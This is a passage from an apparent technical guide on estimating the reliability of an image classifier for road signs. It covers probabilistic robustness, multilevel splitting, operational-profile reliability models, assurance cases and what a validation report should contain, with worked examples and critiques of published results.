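An adversarial search can show that the classifier gets some image close to a photograph wrong, but not how many nearby images it gets wrong. The classifier might misclassify one photograph of a stop sign under half of all small changes and another under one in a billion, and a good enough search would find an error in both cases. The difference matters when sensor noise, vibration or dirt on the lens alters images by chance.

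### Whether errors exist and how common they are

*Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that the classifier's answer stays correct under a random perturbation of a given image. For an image x with correct label y, it is

PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

where f is the classifier's answer and δ is a perturbation drawn from a distribution that the testers choose. The worst-case question is whether any permitted δ makes f(x + δ) differ from y.

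The two questions can have very different answers for the same image. In the previous section's example, the score for "stop sign" leads by 5. Changing every colour value by two units can reduce that lead by 24.6, so an attacker can easily cause an error and the image fails the worst-case test. But if the direction of each change is random, the probability of losing the whole lead is below 10⁻¹¹⁰, so the image's probabilistic robustness is practically 1.

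*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the adversarial and probabilistic robustness of 229 networks. One was a ResNet-18 with ordinary training on CIFAR-10. When each colour value could change by about 8 units out of 255, the AutoAttack set of attacks fooled it on every test image. Under uniform random noise with the same limit, the images it normally classified correctly stayed correct 97.64% of the time on average. The errors were unevenly spread, with about 90% of these images staying correct at least 99% of the time and 5% staying correct less than 90% of the time.

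### Why plain random sampling misses rare errors

The obvious way to estimate probabilistic robustness is to perturb a photograph many times at random and count the errors. This needs no new labels as long as the perturbations stay within the limits people tolerate.

If one perturbation in a million causes an error, 10,000 trials include at least one error with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

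When an error turns up, the estimate is at least one in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. In the other 99% of cases, the estimate is zero.

To get a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate, testers need to observe roughly 100 errors, which requires 100 million trials. A computer that classifies 10,000 images a second would take almost three hours to run these trials for one seed and about six weeks for all 360.

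Some claims need less precision. By the rule n ≈ 3/p, 10,000 trials without an error show that fewer than about 0.03% of a seed's perturbations cause errors, which may be enough when the limit on λ is one in 1,000. Rarer errors matter for stricter claims and for systems that classify many images. For example, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces a million in about nine hours.

### Multilevel splitting step by step

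Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called *adaptive multilevel splitting*, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. It gives every perturbed image a score, equal to the classifier's highest score for any wrong label minus its score for the correct one. The result is negative while the classifier is right and reaches zero when it errs. The method then works as follows:

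1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the seed and score them.
2. Keep the worst tenth, the 1,000 images closest to being misclassified. The lowest score among them becomes the threshold.
3. Copy these images at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a series of small random steps. Undo any step that takes the image outside the permitted range or below the threshold.
5. Score the new images and repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches zero.
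6. Multiply the fractions that passed each threshold.

Step 4 turns the identical copies into a fresh random sample of the images above the threshold. (The rule for undoing steps is for uniform noise; for other distributions, it also depends on how probable each image is.) For a sign photograph, a run might look like this:

| Round | Threshold | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
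| 1 | −3.8 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | −2.9 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | −2.1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | −0.6 | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 6 | 0 (error) | 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The share of errors in the last round is usually not exactly a tenth. If 2,300 of the 10,000 images in round 6 were errors, the estimate would be 0.1⁵ × 0.23, or 2.3 in a million.

If the classifier makes no errors near the seed, the threshold keeps rising without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop and report zero when the product falls below a cut-off, which was about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. Even with that cut-off, the method would report zero for the stop sign with a lead of 5, although an attacker could easily make the classifier misread it. A result of zero therefore means either that errors are rarer than the cut-off or that the method missed them.

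The advantage over plain sampling grows as errors become rarer. The table compares how many classifications each method needs for a standard error of about a tenth of the estimate, with 1,000 steps per copy as in the main experiment by Webb and colleagues.

| Error probability | Plain sampling | Splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 50 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 80 million |
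| 1 in a trillion | 100 trillion | 110 million |

When the error rate is one in a million, splitting only halves the work, although using fewer steps would reduce it further. It is sensible to start with 10,000 plain trials per seed, which takes about six minutes for all 360 seeds, and to use splitting only where these trials produce too few errors for a good estimate.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties and satisfied the other 328. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling missed eight of them even with ten billion samples per property. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

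For image classifiers, splitting and plain sampling agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to work. The largest classifier was a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, for which splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate and plain sampling took about an hour. This agreement is weaker evidence that splitting is accurate for very rare errors, because there was no independent estimate to compare it with.

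### When splitting gives the wrong answer

Splitting relies on the small random steps to spread the copies out. If there are too few steps, or most of them have to be undone, the copies stay close to the images they came from, which statisticians call *poor mixing*. Ten thousand images then provide only as much information as far fewer well-spread ones would, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

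Images with more colour values need more steps. For a network that read MNIST digits, Webb and colleagues got acceptable results with 250 steps and very accurate ones with 1,000. For CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values, they needed more steps for comparable accuracy and tried up to 2,000. Sign images have four times as many values as CIFAR-10 images. Testers should therefore double the number of steps until the estimate stops changing, and repeat the whole calculation several times to see how much the estimate varies.

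Errors in isolated pockets are harder to detect. Suppose one perturbation in a million causes an error, all these errors lie in one pocket, and the score starts to rise towards an error only in a surrounding region that makes up one in 100,000 of the neighbourhood. The first 10,000 images have only about a 10% chance of including one from this region. In runs that miss it, the worst tenth comes from elsewhere, perhaps from areas where the score never exceeds −0.5. Small steps from copies of those images will probably never reach the pocket.

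Repeating the calculation doesn't reliably reveal this problem, because there is about a 37% chance that ten runs would all miss the region. A gradient-based attack is a useful check. If it finds an error near a seed for which splitting returned zero, testers can sample around that error to see whether it belongs to a larger region of errors.

The method also needs a score that changes gradually. If a supplier reveals only the classifier's labels, testers cannot tell a near miss from a safe image. Rounding the colour values before classification can have a similar effect, because many perturbed images then get the same score.

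### Training for rare errors or for no errors

Developers can make a classifier more robust by training it on images with random noise or on adversarial examples. *PRBench* compares 13 training methods. The table gives results for five ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, tested with uniform noise of up to about 8 or 31 units. CVaR training focuses on the most damaging of several random perturbations. AT-PR looks for the adversarial examples surrounded by the largest regions of other errors and trains on them.

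| Training | Accuracy | Correct under AutoAttack | Robustness to noise of 8 | Robustness to noise of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% |
| Adversarial examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% |

Training on adversarial examples improved both kinds of robustness, and it worked better than training on random noise even when the test used random noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally produces probabilistic robustness as a by-product, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

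However, the last two columns count only images that the network classified correctly before the noise was added. A network that gets fewer ordinary images right therefore has fewer images on which to fail. Multiplying robustness by accuracy gives the share of all test images that are correct both before and after noise:

| Training | Noise of 8 | Noise of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
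| Random noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The ordinary network does nine percentage points better than the one trained on adversarial examples when noise is weak, but much worse when noise is strong. The best training for the sign classifier therefore depends on how noisy its camera is, and on whether adversarial training reduces accuracy on clear photographs.

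The two kinds of robustness can also move in opposite directions. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) derives a lower limit on probabilistic robustness and turns it into a training method. The method generates adversarial examples by a partly random search and gives less weight to the most extreme ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised probabilistic robustness at the largest perturbation scale from 77.03% under standard adversarial training to 80.62%, but lowered accuracy under a gradient attack from 45.80% to 32.53%.

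The weighting's contribution to the improvement is less clear. Without it, the same method still reached 79.81%, so most of the gain came from how the method generates examples. The practical version also replaces a constant from the theory with a much smaller one (the paper's example is 0.001). At that value, an image with a loss of 5 gets 99.5% as much weight as one with a loss of zero, so a large effect is unlikely. When the researchers added the weighting to standard adversarial training, robustness rose in three of the four combinations of network and dataset but fell from 77.03% to 75.97% in this one.

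### Putting a guaranteed limit on the error rate

The share of errors among a few random perturbations can be misleading. Suppose testers want at most 1% of an image's perturbations to cause errors, and they try 100. If the true share is 2%, they will see at most one error about 40% of the time. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) therefore applies an exact statistical test to each image.

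The testers choose a tolerance t, the largest acceptable share of errors, and a significance level a. If they find k errors in n random perturbations, they calculate how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true share were t:

P = Σ (n choose i) tⁱ (1 − t)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

The image passes if P is no greater than a. With t and a both at 10%, 22 perturbations without an error are enough, because 0.9²² is just under 0.1. With both at 1%, it takes 459.

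Mu and Lim then combine the results into a limit on *tower robustness*, the probability that the classifier is correct on a random perturbation of a random image. If a share S of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − t) × (S − a) / (1 + a)

If 95% of the images pass with t and a at 1%, the lower limit is 92.1%. With both at 10%, it drops to 69.5%, and even a classifier that passed on every image would have a limit of at most 73.6%. Strict settings give higher limits here, so there is no temptation to choose lenient ones.

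The limit treats S as known, but testers measure it on a sample of images, so with 360 seeds it has its own sampling error. If testers only want the overall error rate, it is simpler to draw 10,000 random test images, perturb each one once and count the errors. If 9% are wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 8.4% to 9.6%. Testing each image separately is more useful for finding fragile images.

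Mu and Lim report that CVaR training reached a lower limit above 90.6% on CIFAR-10, while training on adversarial examples reached slightly more than 80%. This seems to contradict *PRBench*, where CVaR had the lower robustness. The results probably differ because tower robustness also counts images that the network misclassifies without noise. When we count those images in the *PRBench* results for weak noise, CVaR leads there too, by 88.7% to 83.5%.

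### The answer depends on the assumed perturbations

Probabilistic robustness requires a distribution of perturbations, and testers rarely know the right one. Uniform noise is easy to generate but is a poor model of real changes to camera images. It changes each colour value independently, whereas blur and shadows change neighbouring values together.

Even the choice among simple kinds of noise affects measured robustness. At the 31-unit limit, the ordinary network in *PRBench* had a robustness of 47.07% under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise (which follows a bell curve) and 29.79% under Laplace noise (which has a sharper peak and longer tails). The robustness of the network trained on adversarial examples varied much less, from 91.29% to 94.85%.

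More realistic changes can have a much larger effect than weak pixel noise. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks on microscope images of bowel tissue in nine classes, using six kinds of corruption. Some of the results were:

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Poor focus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
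| Changed colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

ResNet-18 classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. ResNet-50 did better, but its advantage almost disappeared under motion blur. The figures for corrupted images are averages over the corruptions that the researchers generated. To apply them to a hospital, someone would have to show that its microscopes produce similar blur about as often.

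Testers of a sign classifier can measure some of these distributions. Motion blur, for example, depends mainly on the car's speed, the exposure time and the distance to the sign, all of which a test vehicle can record. Because such a perturbation has only a few settings, testers can also try a fine grid of them and weight each result by how often that setting occurs, which avoids the difficulties of splitting.

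Where measurement isn't possible, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose a more pessimistic estimate. Instead of fixing one distribution, the assessor specifies a set of possible ones and looks for the distribution in that set with the lowest robustness:

1. Start with a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions that generate small patterns.
2. Enlarge each pattern smoothly to the size of the image and keep it within the permitted limit.
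3. Using the training images and the classifier's gradients, adjust the mixture so that its patterns reduce the lead of the correct label.
4. Draw new patterns from the final mixture, add them to the test images that the classifier normally gets right, and count how often it stays correct.

For CIFAR-10, with a limit of 16 units, the results were:

| Network | Uniform noise | Learned distribution | AutoAttack |
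|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.21% | 76.29% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.94% | 86.84% | 0.00% |
| VGG16 | 93.36% | 74.53% | 0.00% |
| WideResNet-50 | 96.25% | 81.32% | 0.01% |

The learned distribution changes the networks' ranking as well as their figures. ResNet-18 is the best of the four under uniform noise but third under the learned distribution. A team that chose a network using uniform noise alone could pick one that performs badly under smoother disturbances.

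The estimate is still not a guaranteed lower limit, because the search may miss the worst distribution in the set. This happened in the ResNet-18 experiments, which compared patterns that could depend on the image with patterns that could not. The first kind includes the second as a special case, so its lowest robustness can't be higher than the second's. Yet the search found 84.17% for the first kind and 73.25% for the second. Making the mixture depend on the correct label instead reduced the figure to 64.88%, well below the 76.29% in the table.

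The method still requires assumptions, because the assessor has to decide which distributions belong in the set. Wang and colleagues prove that if the set includes every possible distribution, the measure equals worst-case robustness, because one of those distributions always produces an adversarial example if one exists. For these four networks, the result would then fall to about zero. The estimate is useful only if the set excludes disturbances that the camera can't produce and includes all those that it can.

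An attacker doesn't draw perturbations from any such set. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are. Testers should therefore give more weight to the adversarial search results for stickers, and use probabilistic robustness for blur, noise and dirt.

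## Combining the cells into one reliability figure

Testers can now estimate how often random changes to one photograph make the classifier misread it. To turn many such estimates into the error probability λ, they have to weight each one by how often the car meets images of that kind. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues published a model that does this for classifiers that developers have finished training. If a share Opᵢ of all use falls in cell i, and the classifier misreads a share λᵢ of the images in that cell, then

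λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

This is the same weighted sum as for clear light, rain and snow, but each cell is small enough that all its images should have the same correct label.

### The model step by step

Zhao and colleagues explain the model with a puzzle set by Siemens Mobility, a rail technology company. An unknown process scatters points over a square with sides of length 1, and each point belongs to one of two classes. The assessor has to give an upper limit on the probability that a trained classifier mislabels the next point. The model works as follows:

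1. Divide the square into cells small enough to contain only one class. The distances between points with different labels suggested a width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate each cell's share of use from the recorded points.
3. Decide on the correct label for each cell.
4. Draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier labels differently.
5. Multiply each cell's error rate by its share of use, and add the products.

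Step 2 uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on every recorded point and averages the curves. In one dimension, the estimated density at x is

Op(x) = (1 / nh) Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

where X₁ to Xₙ are the recorded points, K is the bell curve and h is its width. Suppose there are three recorded points, at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and h is 0.1. The density is 2.35 at 0.25, between the two neighbours, and 0.12 at 0.55, where there is a gap. Multiplying by the cell width of 0.004 gives shares of 0.94% and 0.05%. This step needs no labels. To see how uncertain the shares are, the assessor draws new samples from the recorded points, with replacement, and repeats the calculation.

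In step 3, a cell that contains labelled points takes their label. If its points have different labels, the true boundary between the classes runs through the cell, and the model sets the cell's error rate to 100% as a conservative assumption. In the many cells with no labelled points, the classifier labels random points, and the model treats the majority label as correct.

Both the shares and the error rates are estimates, so λ has a variance:

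V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[Opᵢ] V[λᵢ] )

Here E is the estimate of a quantity and V is its variance. The first term comes from uncertainty about the cell's share of use, the second from uncertainty about its error rate, and the third, usually tiny, from both together. If λ roughly follows a bell curve, its upper bound at 97.5% confidence is

E[λ] + 1.96 × √V[λ]

To illustrate the formulas, we can treat the three conditions of the early sign classifier as cells. Suppose each error rate is estimated from 1,000 random images, and the shares of use have the standard errors shown, in percentage points.

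| Condition | Share of use | Error rate | Contribution to λ | Part of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear light | 90% ± 1 | 0.2% | 0.18% | 26% |
| Rain or dusk | 9% ± 1 | 5% | 0.45% | 10% |
| Snow, glare or partial occlusion | 1% ± 0.5 | 40% | 0.40% | 64% |

The estimate of λ is 1.03%, with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points and an upper bound of 1.52%. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how often the car meets snow and glare. Recording more journeys would therefore narrow the bound more than labelling more snowy signs would, and it needs no correctness labels.

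### Results that disagree with the test error

Zhao and colleagues applied the model to the puzzle, to two similar sets of points, and to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Data | Test error | Model's estimate of λ | Published upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square (the puzzle) | 1.80% | 0.4891% | 0.4899% |
| Sparser points | 8.00% | 0.8290% | 0.8319% |
| Denser points | 0.79% | 0.5249% | 0.5252% |
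| MNIST | 2.35% | 3.65% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.4% | None |

The estimate is lower than the test error for the point classifiers and higher for the image networks. The researchers attribute this difference to robustness. The point classifiers' predictions rarely change when a point moves slightly, whereas the image networks' predictions often change when noise alters the pixels.

That explains the image results fairly well. The test error includes only mistakes on the original images, but the model's estimate also includes mistakes on altered versions. The alterations can be large, up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 and 26 units out of 255. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in *PRBench* failed on about half of its images at 31 units, so an estimate well above the test error is unsurprising.

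The image estimates also leave out most of the input space. Zhao and colleagues could not check every cell, so they used only those with the largest estimated shares of use. The 23.4% therefore describes noisy versions of the most typical CIFAR-10 images, not how often the network would misread the next image from the full profile. Zhao and colleagues also gave no variance for these results, so there is no upper bound.

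Robustness is a weaker explanation for the points. If the test points come from the operational profile, the test error is an unbiased estimate of λ, however robust the classifier is. The model's figure of 0.49% and the test error of 1.80% then both estimate the same quantity, and they are too far apart for chance to explain unless the test set was very small. For the sparser points, the two estimates differ almost tenfold.

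### Whether the upper bounds are right

The published upper bounds are suspiciously close to the estimates. For the puzzle, the table gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. The formula uses the square root of the variance, 0.002, which would give a bound of 0.0088. The published bound instead equals 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004, which uses the variance itself. The bounds for the other two sets of points follow the same pattern, within rounding.

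Either the column is mislabelled and contains standard deviations, or somebody forgot to take the square root. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a later and longer paper by Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), repeats the three rows unchanged, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

The variance formula cannot give a result as large as 0.000004 for the puzzle. The bell curves have a width of 0.2, so no single cell can receive more than about 0.0064% of use. Even with one recorded point and two trials per cell, the variance would be below 0.000001. The column is therefore almost certainly mislabelled, and the bounds follow from the formula as intended.

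The bounds are still far too tight. The bound of 0.49% is supposed to exceed the true λ with 97.5% confidence, yet the classifier got 1.80% of the test points wrong. Even the wider bound of 0.88% would be less than half that error rate. The formula covers only the random variation in the estimates, so the rest of the gap must come from the model's assumptions.

### Testing the assumptions

Labelling the empty cells by the classifier's own vote hides its most serious errors. Suppose the true boundary between two classes runs down the middle of the square, but the classifier places it 5.5 cells too far to the right. If the points are spread evenly across the 250 columns, the classifier mislabels 5.5 / 250 = 2.2% of them. Suppose also that no cell in the strip between the two boundaries contains a labelled point. In the first five columns of the strip, the classifier votes unanimously for the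 wrong label, so the model assigns them an error rate of zero. The classifier's boundary cuts the sixth column in half, so the model counts that column as 50% wrong. Its overall estimate is therefore 0.5 / 250 = 0.2%, one eleventh of the true value.

This could explain much of the gap between 0.49% and 1.80%. The model assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell, and Dong, Huang and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption where a classifier has "failure regions". They suggest detecting such regions or paying people to label them. For the sign classifier, these regions might contain the images testers most need to find, such as signs with an unfamiliar sticker. Counting every empty cell as an error would be safe but useless, because nearly all cells are empty.

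The model treats every image in a cell as equally likely. But recorded photographs already contain camera noise, so a random sample of road photographs includes the effect of natural noise on λ. Adding uniform noise to those photographs partly counts that effect twice.

Varying the cell size is one way to check this assumption. If the model described the inputs correctly, λ would not depend on how finely the assessor divides the space, because the same images would only be grouped differently. Dong, Huang and colleagues tried several sizes on CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals predict how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The tree appeared less reliable as the cells got larger. They found this intuitive, since larger changes cause more errors, but it means the result depends partly on the cell size the assessor chooses. The assessor bases that size on the distance between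 classes, which is unrelated to how much noise a camera produces.

The variance formula treats the errors in all the estimates as independent, so they mostly cancel out over 62,500 cells. The errors can't be fully independent, because the shares of use have to add up to 100%, so if one cell's share is too high, the others are too low in total. Neighbouring cells also get their shares from the same recorded points, because a bell curve with a width of 0.2 is 50 times as wide as a cell.

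Errors shared across cells don't cancel out. If all the error rates in the puzzle were 10% too low, for example because of the voting rule, λ would be too low by about 0.05 percentage points, more than 100 times the published standard deviation of 0.0004 points. Dong, Huang and colleagues say they made the independence assumption largely to keep the mathematics manageable and that it is hard to justify in practice. They expect a Bayesian model could relax it.

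The operational profile, which gives each cell's share of use, is accurate only if the recorded inputs represent real use, and balanced training sets do not. Dong, Huang and colleagues propose building a separate operational dataset from the records of similar products, adjusted by experts and supplemented with simulated images. They also suggest updating the profile while the system is in use and automatically detecting sudden changes.

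According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, records of use may contain few examples from important groups of tasks, and users' feedback may be selective. A car's records could be similarly biased if, for example, its software saves images only when the driver brakes hard.

Given these problems, testers should estimate λ from a random sample of labelled images, as described earlier, and use the cell model to find which kinds of image contribute most to it. If the two estimates of λ disagree, the one from the random sample is more trustworthy because it needs fewer assumptions.

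### Sampling cells when there are too many to check

Even in two dimensions, the model needs 62,500 error rates. At 0.04 seconds per cell, that takes about 42 minutes. CIFAR-10 takes 6.74 seconds per cell and has far more cells than any computer could check. Dong, Huang and colleagues therefore changed the method for images:

1. Use a variational autoencoder to compress every recorded image into eight latent numbers for MNIST or 16 for CIFAR-10.
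2. Estimate the density of the images in this latent space. The density at each image becomes its weight, wᵢ.
3. Decode these numbers back into an image, and treat the small range of pixel changes around it as a cell.
4. Choose k of these cells at random and estimate their error rates by multilevel splitting.
5. Take the weighted average.

The formulas are

E[λ] = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] = ( Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]² ) / (k − 1)

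This variance reflects only the choice of cells. It treats each weight and each error rate as exact.

The results for images changed considerably from the first paper:

| Network | Test error | Estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

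For the ordinary MNIST network, the first paper's estimate was 3.65%, about 77 times the new one. The new estimate is only a fiftieth of the network's test error, even though it includes noisy images that should be harder to classify. The estimate of 9.7% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network is also hard to believe, because that network misclassifies 16% of the test images.

One likely reason is that the method counts the operational profile twice. If the recorded images follow the profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among the randomly chosen cells, and multiplying by the density gives them extra weight again. Suppose 1,000 recorded sign images consist of 900 in clear light, 90 in rain or at dusk, and 10 in snow or glare. The plain average of their error rates is 1.03%, the correct value. With additional weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the average falls to 0.25%,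 because the images in snow or glare then have almost no weight. If the dataset represents real use, which is an assumption of the model, the weights should be equal. Dong, Huang and colleagues also report averages with equal weights, and for MNIST these were much higher than the weighted ones.

Training images are probably another reason. The MNIST experiment used 70,000 cells, as many as there are images in the whole dataset, and 60,000 of those images are for training. Networks usually make fewer mistakes near images they were trained on. The ordinary MNIST network misread 0.51% of its training images and 2.35% of the test images. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misread 0.13% of its training images and 16.28% of the test images. An assessor should therefore build cells only around images that were not used in training.

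Dong, Huang and colleagues also tried the method on robots, including a small wheeled one that had to recognise five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training lowered its detector's average precision, a standard score with a maximum of 1, from 0.99 to 0.80 on test images. For the one-way sign, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.52. The researchers warn that in such a case adversarial training can make the system less reliable overall, because the system loses more on ordinary images than it gains on altered ones. They summarise the idea behind the model as reliability = generalisability × robustness, where generalisability means doing well on new images, so a developer needs to consider both factors.

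### Using the figure in a safety argument

An error probability doesn't show by itself that a vehicle is safe. Dong, Huang and colleagues place it in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The top claim is that the whole vehicle is acceptably safe, and the argument leads down to the classifier in stages:

- The vehicle is acceptably safe if it meets a complete and valid list of safety requirements.
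- Engineers work out what could go wrong and trace each accident back through a chain of events. For an underwater inspection robot, a misread object could lead to erratic steering and then to a collision with a pipeline.
- A *fault tree* combines these chains and shows how often each component may fail if the accident is to stay rare enough. For the classifier, this gives a limit on λ at a stated confidence level.
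- The reliability model provides the evidence that λ is below the limit.

The extension turns each assumption of the model into a claim that the assessor has to support for the particular system, such as that the cells are small enough and that the recorded images represent real use. This is probably the most useful part of the extension, because readers could otherwise overlook the assumptions behind a precise-looking bound.

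Dong, Huang and colleagues also define more carefully what counts as an input. A camera may film the same sign for several seconds, so they count only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to classify. This makes it more reasonable to treat the inputs as independent, but it also means that λ covers only the first classification of each object. The vehicle must also locate the object accurately, detect it in time and track it, and they leave the reliability of these functions to future work.

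*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes this kind of reliability modelling as a bottom-up process that starts from a component and depends on data and repeated assessment of trained models. The fault tree works top-down, from the accidents engineers want to prevent to the component.

### Later reliability models

Recent work still uses the operational profile but has mostly moved away from small cells. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the profile to language models, whose reliability depends on which tasks people give them.

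Salako and Muhammad extend *conservative Bayesian inference*, which combines test results with what the assessor already believed, for use with classifiers in vehicles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible value of λ, and few assessors could justify that much detail. The conservative version needs only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% confident that the classifier meets its design target". It gives the least favourable result from all the distributions that fit those beliefs.

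Suppose the design target for the sign classifier is one error in 10,000, the claim is that λ is at most one in 1,000, and the classifier gets 3,000 random images right. In the worst case, a classifier that meets its target has a λ of exactly one in 10,000, and one that misses it has a λ just above one in 1,000. The first would pass the test with a probability of 74% and the second with a probability of 5%. The assessor's confidence in the claim is then at least

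(0.9 × 0.74) / (0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99%

If the assessor had been only 50% confident at the start, the result would be about 94%. The initial belief therefore needs its own evidence. Dong, Huang and colleagues suggest that their model could provide that evidence, but an estimate several times lower than the test error would be a dangerous starting point.

This approach doesn't divide up the images, estimate densities or use votes from the classifier. It still needs correct labels, and Salako and Muhammad don't model uncertainty about them. They do offer a way to check how much the conclusion depends on the inputs being independent, by assigning limited confidence to that assumption instead of treating it as certain.

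### Adding an attacker

All these figures describe a world in which nobody is trying to fool the classifier. An obvious way to include attacks is to treat them as another condition with its own share of use. If a share s of the images come from an attacker, the total error probability is

(1 − s) × natural error probability + s × error probability under attack

The early sign classifier has a natural error probability of 1.03%. Suppose it misreads 40% of attacked images. The table compares it with a second invented classifier, trained on adversarial examples, that misreads 2% of ordinary images and 15% of attacked ones.

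| Share of images attacked | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.03% | 2.00% |
| 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.01% |
| 1% | 1.42% | 2.13% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 3.3% |

The total for the first classifier more than quadruples between the second row and the last, although the classifier itself has not changed. The first classifier is better when attackers produce less than about 3.7% of the images, and the second is better above that.

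Nobody knows what share of signs will be under attack. We can't estimate it from recordings of past journeys, because the number of attacks depends on what people decide to do, and that may change once they learn that a sticker can fool the classifier. The share also varies from car to car. If somebody puts a sticker on one of the 50 signs along a commuter's route, 2% of the signs that the commuter's car passes are under attack, while a car in the next town passes none.

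A single total would also give developers poor incentives. If an assessor assumes that 0.1% of images are attacked, halving the first classifier's error rate under attack, from 40% to 20%, lowers the total by 0.02 percentage points. A developer could lower it more by reducing natural errors from 1.03% to 1.00%, which would leave the classifier almost as easy to fool.

Testers should therefore report the two figures separately. The 2025 paper on language models makes the same distinction, noting that security requires analysing a malicious actor while reliability can be studied without one. Dong, Huang and colleagues also give security its own branch of the safety argument, but they leave it empty.

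The natural error probability should be reported with its confidence bound and operational profile, and the error rate under attack with details of the search that produced it. A better search could raise the 40% but would not change the 1.03%. A user who has reason to assume a particular share of attacks, such as a city where vandals have already altered signs, can still combine the two figures with the formula above.

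## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Somebody has to accept or reject the validation, perhaps a safety manager at the car maker or an official at a certification authority. This person probably took no part in the testing and so needs enough detail to repeat the calculations. The testers should have set the acceptance limits before they saw any results.

The table shows what a validation report should contain, with invented entries for the early sign classifier.

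| Part | Example entry | Reason to send it back |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Version 1.0 misreads fewer than 1.5% of images, at 95% confidence | The testers chose the limit after seeing the results |
| Operational profile | 10,000 images from recorded journeys, with dates, regions and camera type | No winter journeys |
| Labelling | Three people per image, who did not see the classifier's answer; rules for unreadable signs | Nobody measured how often the labels are wrong |
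| Cells | Tests in 973 of 1,024 combinations; about 0.4% of use falls in the rest | A coverage percentage without the share of use |
| Estimate | 1.03%, with an upper bound of 1.37%, from 1,000 labels in three strata | No sampling method or formula |
| Adversarial tests | Of 156 obligations, 12 proved free of errors, 128 searched without finding one, 16 with an error | No description of the search |

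The limit on λ normally comes from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. However, a single limit can hide a serious weakness. The early classifier misreads 40% of signs that are partly hidden or seen in snow or glare, yet its overall λ is only 1.03%. If drivers will rely on it in snow, the assessor needs either to set a separate limit for those images or to approve the classifier only for other conditions.

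Adversarial tests need their own limits, such as "no sticker covering up to 5% of a stop sign may change the classifier's answer". Stickers are a more realistic threat to a car than pixel changes, so one small sticker that makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign could justify rejecting it, however low λ is.

### How the sampling design can decide the verdict

Suppose the testers label 1,000 images and estimate λ at 1.03%. Only an error probability above the limit matters, so they calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound:

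estimate + 1.645 × standard error

| Design | Standard error (points) | Upper bound | Verdict at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified, with the best allocation | 0.205 | 1.37% | Pass |
| Simple random | 0.319 | 1.56% | Fail |

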